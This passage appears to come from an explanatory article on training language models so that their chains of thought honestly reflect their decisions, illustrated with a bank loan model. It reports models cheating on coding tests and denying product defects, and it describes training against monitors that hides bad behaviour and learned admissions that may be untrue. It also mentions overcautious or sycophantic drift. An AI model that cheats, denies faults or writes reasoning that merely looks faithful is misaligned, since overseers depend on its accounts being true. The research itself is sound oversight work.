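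The models' behavior also changed. The coding model cheated in 26.6% of cases instead of 86.3%, and the customer-service model denied defects in 24.5% instead of 55.6%. Anwar and colleagues distinguish revelation, in which the model exposes what it was already doing, from replacement, in which it comes to do something else. In the coding case, most of the gain in correct programs came from replacement. Replacement is welcome in a model that cheats, but it can mislead anyone trying to explain a past decision. If the supplier trains the loan model in this way and then asks it about last month's refusal, a clear answer may describe how the new model decides rather than how the old one did.

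The gains were smaller with models whose reasoning was undamaged. One monitor read partial chains from a 7-billion-parameter model and predicted whether the response would be safe. Its balanced accuracy rose by 5 to 11 points on three sets of harmful requests. The team also used Du and colleagues' test for steps that noticeably change the probability of the answer. With a cue in the prompt, the share of gpt-oss-20b's chains containing such a step rose from 24% to 32%, but the confidence intervals overlap widely and the chains had more than doubled in length.

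Anwar and colleagues call their evidence on faithfulness tentative. In the coding and customer-service cases, the reasoning influenced the output more after training and agreed with it more often, but on the harmful requests its influence didn't increase. They study whether the reasoning carries usable signs of what the model will do, not whether it fully accounts for the computation.

The method can't teach a model to disclose an influence that never varies between the chains it compares. In the loan example, the reward compares chains written for the same file, which always contains the note. If the note made refusal certain whatever the model wrote, every probability in the formula would be 1, and the reward would be zero for both honest and misleading chains.

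A second gap comes from the theory. An earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026), splits the total into two parts:

*I*(*O*; *Z* | *X*) = *I*(*Y*; *Z* | *X*) + *I*(*O*; *Z* | *X*, *Y*).

*X*, *Z* and *O* are the prompt, the chain and the output, and *Y* is the property of the output that an overseer cares about, such as whether the bank refuses the loan. Training raises the left side but does not necessarily raise the first term on the right. For example, the reasoning might become a better predictor of the refusal letter's wording but not of the refusal itself. In that paper's experiments, though, higher mutual information generally went with better monitoring.

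### Consistency as a training goal

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose a more general objective and report no new experiments for it. Standard training scores one response at a time, so it can't detect faults that appear only when someone compares responses. They would add a function φ that scores a set of inputs and outputs together, and train the model to maximize

*𝓛*(*θ*) + *λ* × E[φ(*x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x*<sub>n</sub>, *y*<sub>1</sub>, …, *y*<sub>n</sub>)].

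*𝓛* is the ordinary training objective, and *θ* is the model's parameters. The related inputs are *x*<sub>1</sub> to *x*<sub>n</sub>, and the model's outputs on them are *y*<sub>1</sub> to *y*<sub>n</sub>. E is the average over runs, and *λ* is the weight given to consistency. For chains of thought, the second input is a copy of the first with changes to the factors described as decisive in the chain. φ is 0 if the model's two answers fit its reasoning and −1 if they don't.

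The loan figures illustrate how this would work for runs in which the model refused the original application. If the chain names job tenure as the decisive factor, the second file changes tenure to ten years. The model still refuses half the time, so φ averages −0.50. If the chain names both tenure and the note, the second file changes both. The model then refuses in 20% of runs, so φ averages −0.20. The fuller explanation correctly scores higher, but a chain that named every item in the file might score just as well, because this version of φ has no penalty for naming factors that made no difference.

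A model could also become consistent by changing its decisions. The loan model might start refusing everyone who has been in their job for only a short time, with or without a note, and its old letter would then be true. Pres and colleagues think this kind of change can be useful in itself, because a model could learn to behave as a good description of it says. Whether the bank wants the change depends on the description. They acknowledge that a model might instead learn to give vague or overcautious answers that never contradict each other, and they recommend combining consistency with rewards for helpfulness or limiting how much the model may change. They also cite evidence that consistency training can amplify a model's tendency to agree with its users.

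### When training rewards appearance

A developer could instead reward reasoning for the grade that a reader gives it. Training strengthens whatever raises the grade, and in an account of the loan decision, improving the prose is often easier than listing the causes more accurately. Earlier work that Anwar and colleagues review found that training directly against a monitor can leave bad behavior in place while making it harder to see. Rewarding a model when a monitor judges it correctly gave only limited and inconsistent gains.

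A failed coherence check gives the bank some warning that a letter is unfaithful. If the supplier trained the model until every letter passed, the bank would lose that warning, and the letters might be no more faithful than before.

Each of the newer methods ties its reward or its update to something other than a reader's approval. Counterfactual Simulation Training uses the model's actual decision on a second input, mutual-information training uses the model's output probabilities, and the information-flow methods don't grade the text at all. This should make it harder, though not impossible, for a model to succeed by writing explanations that only look right. Counterfactual Simulation Training still relies on a simulator that reads the explanation, and the rewritten examples teach wording as well as facts. A model could learn to write that it followed a colleague whenever a file contains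 a colleague's note, even if the note didn't affect its decision. The low false-alarm rate on the logic problems is evidence against such a simple habit, but the poor results with cues against an option show that the learned honesty can be narrow.

The bank can look for such habits by testing influences that the training didn't cover, and by checking files in which the note is present but doesn't affect the decision. If the reasoning still cites the note as an influence in those files, the model is repeating a learned admission regardless of whether it is true. These checks are only useful while the supplier keeps them out of the training data.

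None of these studies reports a trial on a frontier model. Hase and Potts used the largest model, with 235 billion parameters, and Anwar and colleagues used the next largest, gpt-oss-120b. Jia and colleagues trained models of up to 12 billion parameters and list frontier models as future work. Larger Qwen models gained more from Counterfactual Simulation Training than the smallest one did, which is mildly encouraging. But all the models in these experiments are weaker than Astra, and Anwar and colleagues leave open whether their gains would last through further training or hold up if a model tried to evade monitoring, especially as models become more capable without written reasoning. All the methods that change a model require access to its weights, so a bank that uses a hosted model can only ask the developer whether it has tried them, and test the resulting model.
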